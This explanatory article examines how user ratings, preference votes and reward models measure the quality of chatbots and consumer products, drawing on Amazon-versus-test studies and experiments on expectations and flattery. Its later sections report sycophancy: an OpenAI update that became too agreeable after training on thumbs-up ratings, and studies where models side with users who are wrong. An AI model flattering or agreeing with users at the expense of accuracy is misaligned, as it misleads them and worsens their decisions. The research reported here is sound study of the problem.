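# How well user ratings and preference scores measure the quality of AI systems

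## What are user ratings supposed to measure?

User ratings are judgements that people record about a product, such as stars on a shopping site, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or a choice of the better of two answers. Companies that build AI systems collect large numbers of them to compare one version of a model with the next, to rank models against each other, and to train them. In all these uses, the rating is a proxy for what one cares about, which is usually whether the system does its job. A person who has just read an answer may not be able to tell whether it does.

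Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out. It immediately tells her one month, in a friendly, well-organized answer that includes a letter ready to sign. She clicks the thumbs-up and sends the letter. Five weeks later, her landlord points out that her contract requires two months and bills her for the difference, but the company's records still count her rating as a success.

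The answer had poor underlying quality, which is how well it did its job as shown by tests, expert checks or later outcomes. Its perceived quality, or how good it seemed to the person using it, was high when she rated it. Her rating honestly recorded how the answer seemed to her, which was all she could judge by.

Users can be more or less satisfied with an answer than its quality warrants. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied programmers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. They warn that a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that he does not understand. An answer can also have faults other than factual errors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that some users had sent messages the AI drafted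 for them and later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got thumbs-up at an above-baseline rate. This may be a weakness of ratings made on the spot, and, as the researchers allow, some people may also want to hand decisions over.

Sometimes perceived quality is the right standard. If the tenant had asked for a limerick about her landlord, her rating would have been an almost complete measure of its quality.

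### Who judges what, and when

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, classify evaluations by who judges (the user or a third party), what they judge (the final output or the whole process of reaching it), and the criterion (quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment). Quality and preference can differ, since a reader can dislike a story and still think it is good. These choices can change how models rank. With models of the GPT-3 generation, they found that the model that did worst in tests without a user could match or beat the others when people worked with it.

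The four common channels for ratings differ along the same lines, and also in timing.

| Channel | Who judges | What they judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb in a product | The user who asked | One answer, within the user's own task | Usually just after reading |
| Vote between two anonymous answers | A visitor to a comparison site, such as Chatbot Arena | Two answers to the visitor's own prompt, without model names | After reading both, usually before acting on either |
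| Paid annotation | A crowdworker or hired expert with written instructions | Answers to prompts that mostly come from other people | During the job, with no view of what followed |
| Star rating | A buyer or user | The product as a whole | Any time from first use to months later |

A paid annotator given the tenant's question could look up tenancy law, if she had the time and willingness, but she would not have the contract, which the tenant had and did not think to check. Only the star rating leaves much time for the landlord's letter to arrive before the rating is given.

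Few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks in spring 2025, through about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The developers rated about 200 turns, or 0.6 per cent, spread over 2 per cent of the conversations. Users rarely express satisfaction in writing either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25 per cent of user messages, since people who have what they came for often just leave. Treating the average thumbs rating as the opinion of all users therefore assumes that the few who rate are representative.

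### From one judgement to a trained model

Suppose an annotator reads answers A and B and picks A. This is a preference judgement. To get from a pile of such choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer (or each AI system) a score $s$ and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that people prefer one over the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

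When A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher scorer a 70 per cent chance, and a gap of 1.7 gives it 85 per cent. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no point that means "good enough". If A and B both tell the tenant to give one month's notice, the annotator still picks one, and the winner's score still rises.

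A developer cannot ask people about every answer a model writes in training, so it trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. *C2* (2026) describes reward models as "learned proxies for human preferences". In the standard method, the developer adjusts the reward model until it tends to give a higher score (the reward) to the answers people chose than to the ones they rejected. The reward model can then grade text that no human has read, but it makes errors of its own, which a later section covers.

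Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's grades of its responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses. It then writes responses to prompts, the company scores them using several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The company tests a finished candidate for capability and safety, and experienced staff try it by hand. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Once a model is public, visitors to comparison sites also vote on its answers, and the sites' operators turn the votes into a preference score and a leaderboard rank.

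The same kind of judgement can therefore be used both to train a model and to evaluate it. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for an update of its model GPT-4o, and these ratings were also among the update's launch metrics. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more accurate. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

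Human feedback is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer against a known solution. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model applies to the answer and combines into one number. With either method, someone still has to decide what is worth rewarding, including how much correctness should count relative to style or length.

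Training methods in 2026 differ in how much they rely on human raters. Sharma and colleagues write that training now often includes material that developers generate from written specifications or "constitutions", and that human feedback still plays a central part. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks. It uses people only at the end, when three non-expert annotators compare answers as what the paper calls an auxiliary sanity check. *C2*, by contrast, uses people's choices between answers to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them, so human preferences influence the written criteria. How much commercial systems rely on human ratings is hard to establish. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its own written rules and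 "do users like them" among the things it considers, but gives no weights.

### Validity and reliability

Whether a rating is a good measure depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a score measures a particular thing, so a score can be valid for one use and not for another. The tenant's thumbs-up is strong evidence that she liked the answer, weak evidence that the answer was correct, and almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe to consult on legal matters.

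Tests need the same scrutiny as user ratings. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a system's score on a particular set of mathematics problems is useful only as an estimate of whether it can do mathematics. That estimate can be wrong if the problems appeared in the model's training data or the answer key contains mistakes. So when a rating and a test disagree, the test is not necessarily right.

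Evidence for validity can show that the questions cover the thing of interest (content validity), that the score behaves as theory predicts and agrees with other measures of the same thing (construct validity), or that it matches an outside standard (criterion validity). In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow this framework from the branch of economics that uses surveys to find out what people would pay for goods such as clean water, where there is no true answer to score against. They gave a water-quality survey to language models and checked, for instance, whether willingness to pay responded to income and to the size of the improvement. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of 75,000 dollars. The two newest passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score, but differed on convergent validity, the agreement between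 different measures. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing such tests shows that a set of answers is coherent, but not that it is correct. The same limit applies to ratings, because people can consistently like something that does not work.

Reliability means only that a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it or when two people make it independently. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers who see good agreement between raters tend to assume the ratings are also valid, which does not follow. For example, two of Nam and colleagues independently labelled the mood of developers' messages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They could tell a pleased developer from an irritated one, but this did not show whether the code was right, and Nam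 and colleagues say that their scores reflect the user's perception. Similarly, ten tenants might all have given the letter about notice a thumbs-up, and their perfect agreement would not have shown that the letter was correct.

A simple formula keeps the two apart. Write $h$ for a rating and $q$ for underlying quality, on the same scale:

$$h = q + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is error that varies from one rating to the next and averages out, such as error from mood, haste or misclicks. Bias is error that remains in the average, for example because most people like a confident tone or because satisfied users don't bother to rate. If the raters are typical of all users, $q$ plus bias is the perceived quality.

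Suppose ratings of a chatbot run 0.4 stars too high on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The standard error of the mean, the typical distance by which chance moves the average, is 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of ratings. Increasing the number of independent ratings from 36 to 3,600 reduces the standard error from 0.2 to 0.02 stars, but the bias remains 0.4 stars.

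More data can make matters worse by making people surer of a mistake. Say that chatbot A deserves 3.6 stars and gains 0.4 from its charm, while chatbot B deserves 3.8 and gains nothing. Their averages will settle near 4.0 and 3.8. With 36 ratings each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, and a careful analyst would say it's unclear which chatbot is rated higher. With 3,600 each, the standard error is under 0.03. The analyst can then be practically certain that A earns higher ratings, and may wrongly report that A is the better product.

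Asking users to choose between two answers cancels out only the biases that favour both answers equally. If two answers are equally good but the tone of one raises its Bradley–Terry score by 0.85, that answer will win 70 per cent of the votes, and no one could tell from the votes alone that its advantage was not in quality.

### What a user is able to see

The likely size of the bias depends on what the rater could observe. Economists have terms for what buyers can judge about a product, and when. Phillip Nelson drew the basic distinction in 1970, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates it. Buyers can judge search qualities, like the style of a dress, by inspection before they purchase, but can judge experience qualities, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods,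 whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

Car repair is the standard example of a service that customers cannot fully judge even after receiving it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer can see whether the fault is gone but, if it is, cannot tell whether the repair was larger than necessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than physicians and their families, who are better placed to judge whether an operation is necessary.

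Most products combine search, experience and credence attributes. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) uses "goods" and "attributes" interchangeably, but acknowledges that "attributes" is more precise. A chatbot's answer has all three too. Its length, layout and tone are search attributes, which anyone can judge by reading it. Whether the code runs or the recipe works is an experience attribute, which the user learns by trying it. Whether a summary left out the key paragraph, or whether working code has a security hole, is a credence attribute for most users.

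These distinctions suggest roughly what each kind of rating measures. Someone who votes between two answers on first reading, or clicks a thumb straight away, judges mainly search attributes. Star ratings given after some weeks of use can also reflect experience attributes. None of these ratings reflects credence attributes unless the rater has unusual knowledge or something goes visibly wrong. Customer loyalty is also a poor measure of credence attributes. In Nelson's account, buyers influence experience qualities mainly by refusing to buy again, and a buyer who never discovers a fault has no reason to do so.

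However, an attribute's category can depend on what a person knows or is told. A patient with medical training can judge a diagnosis that others must take on trust, and a label or disclosure can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute. In the tenant's case, a line telling her to check the notice clause in her contract might have been enough to let her judge the answer before she clicked anything.

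## Do higher-rated products perform better in tests?

Star ratings on shopping sites are easier to check than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers, because organisations like Consumer Reports in the United States buy products, test them under the same conditions and publish scores. Researchers can then compare a product's star rating with its test score.

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared 344,157 Amazon ratings with Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories. It covered only "vertically differentiated" categories, in which buyers broadly agree on what makes one product better than another, as they might for air filters but not for novels. The data also included prices, measures of brand image and, according to The Conversation, resale values from two independent sources.

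The higher-rated of two products performs better in tests 57 per cent of the time, de Langhe says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. Choosing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so choosing by user rating gives about seven more right choices in every hundred pairs.

That figure fits the average correlation between stars and test scores within a category. It was 0.18, according to Köcher (2018), in *Reaching for the Stars*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the study. If two scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that they put a random pair in the same order is

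$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.18$ this comes to 56 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 would give 67 per cent, and one of 0.9 would give 86 per cent.

Many of the pairs behind the 57 per cent presumably had almost the same rating. When the ratings differed by more than one star, the higher-rated product tested better about 65 per cent of the time, but such large differences are uncommon. Köcher also collected ratings for Amazon's best-selling items in Germany, and in 19 of 20 categories the standard deviation of the average ratings was below 0.5 stars. With a standard deviation of 0.4, only about 8 per cent of pairs would differ by more than a star.

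De Langhe and his co-authors also found that a product's average star rating did not predict its resale price. They looked at resale prices because they reasoned that reliable products keep more of their value.

### Small samples, prices and brands

Noise partly explains the weak link, since many products had only a few ratings, or ratings that varied widely. The 2016 study found that the link was slightly stronger for products with more precise average ratings. In a regression that put all scores on a common scale within each category, a product one standard deviation above the average in stars scored 0.16 standard deviations higher with Consumer Reports. This rose to about 0.22 when the standard error of the average rating was one standard deviation smaller than usual, and fell to about 0.10 when it was one standard deviation larger. The link was therefore weak even for products with precise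 averages, and more ratings would not have strengthened it much.

Cathleen O'Grady described experiments on how shoppers use ratings in an Ars Technica report, which Low (2016) reposted in *User Ratings Are Unreliable*. Some participants looked up pairs of products on Amazon and guessed which one Consumer Reports had scored higher, while others judged which was of better quality. Both groups relied heavily on the average rating, even when only a few people had rated the product. De Langhe and colleagues call this trust an "illusion of validity".

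Among products with equal test scores, buyers also gave higher ratings to more expensive products and premium brands. Brand image explained far more of the variation in ratings than tested quality did. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Navigating by the Stars*, found that consumers believed ratings reflected value for money, or quality minus price. If that were true, the more expensive of two equally good products would have had the lower rating.

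The researchers conclude that price and brand sway people's ratings. Expensive products may also please their owners in ways that the tests do not score. Some later work suggests that higher prices can instead lower ratings. In ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds*, a researcher named Zeng says that paying more raises buyers' standards, so they mark an expensive product down. *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not*, which draws on five laboratory studies and over 400,000 observations from Airbnb, likewise found lower ratings where expectations were higher. Both effects could be real, since the 2016 result is a correlation across different products and does not isolate how price affects a buyer's judgement of any one product.

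### The German replication

Köcher used Stiftung Warentest, the German equivalent of Consumer Reports, in place of Consumer Reports and took star ratings from Amazon's German site. She started with 2,473 electronic products that Stiftung Warentest had tested between 2014 and 2017. She then dropped products that Amazon did not list, products with fewer than five ratings, and categories with fewer than three products. This left 1,322 products in 224 categories, with 239,906 ratings. Köcher and Köcher (2018) published a shorter version of the study as *Should We Reach for the Stars?*

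| | United States, 2016 | Germany, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stars and test scores | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Categories with a negative correlation | 34% | 36% |
| Effect of stars on test score, at a given price | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Effect of price on test score, at a given star rating | 0.34 | 0.31 |

In some categories the better products tended to have lower ratings, but these negative correlations are probably mostly due to chance. The American categories held about eleven products on average and the German ones about six, and correlations from such small groups vary widely. If the true correlation were 0.18 in every category, roughly 31 per cent of the American correlations and 38 per cent of the German ones would still be negative.

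The results in the price rows are more robust. In the German data, price alone accounted for 9.6 per cent of the variation in test scores and stars alone for 0.5 per cent, so price was the better predictor of test results.

TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?* also reports that the test winner had the best average rating in 69 of the 224 categories. Random picks would have matched the test winner in at least 38 categories.

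One result did not replicate in Germany, where more precise average ratings were no better a guide to test performance. It is therefore unclear whether star ratings are more accurate for products with many ratings.

Köcher also tested whether the stars become less accurate as a product ages. For this she used 546 products in 29 categories that Stiftung Warentest had tested more than once. They had been on Amazon for 33 months on average. Among newer products (one standard deviation below the average age), a rise of one standard deviation in stars went with a test score 0.28 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.40. Among older products the figure was about 0.06, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18, so there may be no relation at all. (The thesis prints 0.10, but its other numbers imply 0.06.)

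Köcher's explanation is that early buyers tend to know more about the kind of product and judge it better. One alternative is that older products collected many of their ratings when their competitors were weaker, which could produce the same pattern. She compared old products with new ones at a single moment, and notes that a stricter test would follow the same products and use the date of each rating.

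### The dispute over the standard

The *Journal of Consumer Research* printed three replies in the same issue as the 2016 article. In one, according to Köcher, Itamar Simonson doubted that Consumer Reports scores capture objective quality and pointed to a time when its methods were severely criticized. If he is right, the finding is weaker evidence against user ratings, because even perfect ratings would disagree with a faulty test.

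The replication is good evidence that the test scores are not mostly error, since a separate organisation's tests gave the same correlation. Resale prices are also good evidence. According to The Fiscal Times, Consumer Reports scores predicted them better than user ratings did, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly error. Still, both organisations' tests might leave out the same things, such as looks.

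The Overall Score in Consumer Reports' *Buying Guide 2025* (2025) combines performance tests with surveys of the organisation's members. If the scores in the 2016 study were calculated similarly, both they and the user ratings reflected users' opinions, which should have made the ratings appear to agree with test performance more than they did.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, argue that a low correlation is unsurprising. They mention unresolved statistical issues, differences between buyers and in how they use ratings, changes in ratings over time, and the difficulty of modelling how ratings come about. One statistical issue is noise in the stars and the test scores, and its possible effect is easy to estimate. Suppose half of the variation in each were noise. The standard correction would then raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.36. The higher-rated product would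 still be the better one only 62 per cent of the time, so the stars would remain a poor guide.

The point about change over time does limit the finding, because Köcher's results on product age suggest that a single figure for all products understates the correlation for new ones and overstates it for old ones. The differences between buyers explain why the correlation is low but do not raise it. In *Star Wars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) reply that Winer and Fader misunderstood their goals. Their own claim was that consumers trust average ratings much more than they should, which does not depend on whether marketing professors expected a low correlation.

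Winer and Fader also ask why the low correlation matters, given that buyers consult several sources and that uncorrelated sources make for more efficient decisions. The statistics support them if the stars carry information about something the buyer wants. Suppose that the test score and the stars each have a correlation of 0.4 with a buyer's eventual satisfaction. If the two sources are uncorrelated, the best combination of them has a correlation of 0.57 with satisfaction. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best combination reaches only 0.42, because the second source mostly repeats the first. But a low correlation with Consumer Reports scores doesn't show that the stars are informative, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with those scores.

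The main disagreement is about what buyers want. Simonson asked whether objective performance matters to them, and Robert Kozinets pointed out that the study covers only a narrow slice of consumer experience, which de Langhe and colleagues accept. These objections change how to interpret the study's numbers but don't dispute the numbers themselves. If someone gives five stars to a slow but beautiful kettle, her rating is a poor proxy for its tested performance but may accurately record how much she likes it.

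Buyers seem to care about some of what the tests measure. Köcher compared the Amazon bestseller ranks of 1,220 products with their test scores, star ratings and prices. Test scores on their own accounted for 6.6 per cent of the variation in sales rank, and star ratings for 2.2 per cent. She notes that buyers need not have read the tests, since they can infer some of a vacuum cleaner's performance from its wattage. The link between test scores and sales was weaker among highly rated products, perhaps because shoppers look less closely at a product once they have seen its stars. These are correlations, and other differences between the products could explain them.

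### Safety

Owners can notice most of these qualities in use, at least in principle, but few will ever find out how well a child seat protects in a crash. Consumer Reports assesses crash protection separately from ease of use, which covers the instructions, installation, harness and weight. Parents learn about all of these within days, but measuring crash protection requires a laboratory. For the test protocol it introduced in 2014, Consumer Reports studied research on children's biomechanics, patterns of injury, and crash data from American and Canadian government tests.

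Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer in 1,000 has had a serious crash before writing, and that seat A fails in 20 per cent of such crashes and seat B in 10 per cent. If each seat has 2,000 reviews, we would expect 0.4 reviews reporting a failure for A and 0.2 for B, so most likely neither seat would have any. Even if there were one, a single one-star review would lower an average of 4.5 by less than 0.002 stars. A shopper comparing the averages would have practically no chance of learning that A is twice as likely to fail in a serious crash.

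The 120 categories in the 2016 study included child seats, bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, but the 57 per cent is an average over all the categories and all the qualities that went into the scores. It doesn't measure how well star ratings reflect protection, and for some products, those with higher ratings could even protect people less. An owner may give a smoke alarm two stars because it goes off whenever she makes toast. If the same sensitivity makes it respond faster to a fire, a slower alarm will get the better rating.

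Written reviews can still help with faults that show up in ordinary use, such as a buckle that jams, though they would not help with a helmet shell that cracks only on impact. O'Grady notes that when a handful of buyers among hundreds complain of the same defect, readers get a sense of the failure rate, which a single test score cannot give them.

Safety tests can be badly wrong as well. Consumer Reports (2007) announced that most of the infant car seats it had crash-tested "failed disastrously", and that in one case a test dummy had flown 30 feet. It had meant to simulate side impacts at 38 miles per hour, but the tests had simulated more than 70. The US road-safety regulator repeated the side-impact tests at the intended speed, every seat passed, and Consumer Reports apologised. Parents' reviews were very unlikely to expose the mistake, because very few parents had been in a crash at either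 speed.

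## What besides quality changes a rating?

Two chatbots can do their job equally well and still get different ratings. The difference may come from which users chose to rate, what they had heard beforehand, or how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Each of these factors biases ratings systematically, so averaging more ratings collected the same way doesn't remove its effect.

### Who chooses to rate

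Few users choose to rate a chatbot's answers, and whether they do may depend on how satisfied they are. This is called self-selection.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 800 are pleased with the answer while 200 are not. If 1 per cent of the pleased users and 4 per cent of the others rate the answer, the company receives eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down, an approval rate of 50 per cent when the true rate is 80 per cent. Average star ratings would shift in the same way. If the pleased users would give five stars and the others two, the average over all users would be 4.4, but the average over those who rate would be 3.5.

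Write $p$ for the share of users who are pleased, $a$ for the share of pleased users who click, and $b$ for the share of the others who click. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

In the example this is 4 × ¼, or 1. The company knows only the left-hand side. An approval rate of 80 per cent could mean that 80 per cent of users are pleased and everyone is equally likely to click, or that only half are pleased and they are four times as likely to click as the rest.

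Comparing two versions of a chatbot removes this bias only if $a/b$ is the same for both. Suppose the new version ends each answer by asking whether it helped, and this doubles the clicks from pleased users but doesn't change the number from the others. The company now gets 16 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so approval rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although nobody is more satisfied than before.

Who buys a product also affects its star rating, because people mostly buy what they expect to like. If commuters would give a folding bicycle 4.6 stars and everyone else would give it 3.0, and nine in ten buyers are commuters, its average will be about 4.4. A shopper who wants it for weekend rides may then be disappointed even though every rating was honest. The mix of buyers can also change over time. Köcher's explanation for why stars were a better guide to newer products is that early buyers know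 more.

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing raters by paying people to judge everything they see, but the results still depend on whom they choose. In the HUMAINE project, run by Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then compare them. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of the differences in how individuals judge. Over thousands of people, though, small tendencies still affect the rankings. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's best one rank three to four places higher among Americans than among the British, while the reverse is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models.

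Raters also differ in how often they declare a tie, and a rater's past comparisons help predict future ties. A ranking that counts only decisive votes therefore gives more weight to raters who rarely declare ties.

### What users expected

Even if every user gave a rating, what they had heard about the product could still affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this by misinforming some people about the chatbot they were using. They used three models of increasing ability from each of two families, GPT (from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5) and Claude. Each of the 162 participants first saw a page that named a model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page. Another third saw the page for a better model than the one they were about to use ("oversold"), and the rest saw the page for a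 worse one ("undersold").

The participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a target image, drafted a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. GPT-5 scored what they produced.

Before using the model, participants to whom it had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and those to whom it had been undersold rated it at 4.79. The first group's impressions fell during use and the second group's rose, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. The model people actually used affected the quality of their work, but the researchers detected no effect from how the model was described.

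A flattering description seems to have raised people's initial impression, and the disappointment that followed seems to have lowered it again. The same two effects may explain the conflicting results on price in the previous section. Morabito and colleagues warn companies that overselling a tool risks lower satisfaction later, but in their own results the users given the flattering description still ended up with the better impression.

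The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, participants given the oversold description sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. A company that measured engagement by the number of messages would have thought these users were getting more out of the model. The acronym task was the most open-ended of the three and came last, so it's unclear whether the effect came from the kind of task or from the time spent.

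Morabito and colleagues examined which factors were associated with changes in people's impressions of the model. They measured impressions on two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and one for intelligence. When the model met expectations better by one standard deviation, impressions rose by 0.47 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.50 on the second. The figures were similar for gains in people's confidence about working with the model, at 0.47 and 0.36. For the quality of people's work, they were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero.

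Quality may still affect impressions. With 162 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.11 runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. The quality scores were also noisy, which pulls a coefficient towards zero. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. The two strong predictors are opinions that people gave in the same session as their impressions, so someone in a good mood might have scored everything higher. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales, came at different times and asked about different things. The evidence for the effect of the descriptions is stronger, because the researchers assigned them at random.

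Morabito and colleagues also write that user evaluations, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment does not support this for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, because its participants believed they knew which model they were using, while Chatbot Arena voters compare two unnamed models. A voter who expects great things of chatbots in general brings that expectation to both answers, so it largely cancels out. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the models' identities, as Chatbot Arena does, but note that this helps only if people cannot recognise a model from its answers. It is not known how often voters can.

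The finding about expectations applies much better to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and satisfaction surveys inside a product, where users know the brand and may have read the launch announcement. If a company shows two versions to users who have heard the same things about both, expectations should affect both ratings equally. Expectations are more of a problem when the company compares this year's ratings with last year's, or its own ratings with a competitor's.

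### What people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they care about in AI answers with what they reward in practice. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first said how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then wrote prompts, and up to four models answered each one. The participants scored every answer from 1 to 100, so the results do not depend on who chose to rate.

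Participants rated helpfulness and factual accuracy most important, averaging 90 and 89 out of 100. Length was not on the survey, but of the 12 text features Chen and colleagues measured, it had the strongest link with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than another to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and the model. Relevance to the prompt was associated with scores 3.7 points higher, and lists and headings with scores 1.9 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases, which the researchers used as a rough measure of safety, made almost no difference.

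People who rated an attribute as more important did not give noticeably more weight to the text-based measure of it. Some of these measures were crude, so this result does not show that people didn't know what they wanted. The measure for factual answers counted numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to which answers people found factual. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, people's priorities did match their scores. For instance, people who prioritised factual accuracy or creativity tended to give higher scores to models that others perceived as strong on that attribute. The effect was small, averaging 0.85 points for a one-standard-deviation difference in both the priority and the attribute.

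People do reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, but those perceptions may be inaccurate. Participants found longer answers more factual and informative, and nobody checked whether they were. Participants may well have been right in part, since the median answer was only 57 words, and at that length another sentence often adds something. In Prolific's more recent data, the more verbose answer was slightly less likely to win.

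Asking people to score qualities such as accuracy and style separately may not help much. HUMAINE participants compare two models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then pick an overall winner. A single factor explains 65 per cent of the variation in these five responses. Prolific calls this a halo effect, in which people mostly record a general sense of which model they preferred. A high score for trustworthiness may therefore reflect little more than the person's enjoyment of the conversation.

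Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their ranking of the seven attributes did not predict that weight. The best use of personal information raised the accuracy of predicting which answer a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points.

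### Agreement and flattery

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Several experiments have examined how people respond to such an assistant.

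Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

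Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of these Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives, and the chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

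In all three experiments, participants rated the supportive replies 0.5 to 0.9 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. The supportive replies made them surer that they had been right, by 1.0 to 2.1 points, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not.

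The imagined disputes are better evidence than the live chats that ratings can go up while quality goes down, because the supportive reply contradicted an independent verdict. In the live chats, participants discussed their own conflicts, and nobody could say who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. The supportive chatbot may have been the fairer judge in some of those conversations. The live chats do show that people respond to support in the same direction, though less strongly, when the conflict is their own.

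One of the experiments also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. They rated the reply lower on quality and trust when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their view of the dispute just as much. Users may therefore still be influenced by advice they rate poorly.

Cheng and colleagues compared supportive chatbot replies with disapproving ones. They did not include neutral replies because participants often took these as support. Their results could mean that people enjoy having their side taken, that they dislike a chatbot telling them off, or both.

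### More flattery than the default

Naveed and Fain's experiment is useful here because it included an ordinary assistant for comparison. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed in their written instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two were sycophantic, and the stronger of them was told to agree even when the user was wrong. The fourth, the default, had no special instructions.

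Each version answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer on 82 per cent of questions, the default on 60 per cent, and the most sycophantic on 9 per cent. On ordinary knowledge questions, with nobody arguing, all four versions scored between 53 and 55 per cent. The instructions changed how easily the model gave in to the user but left its general knowledge about the same.

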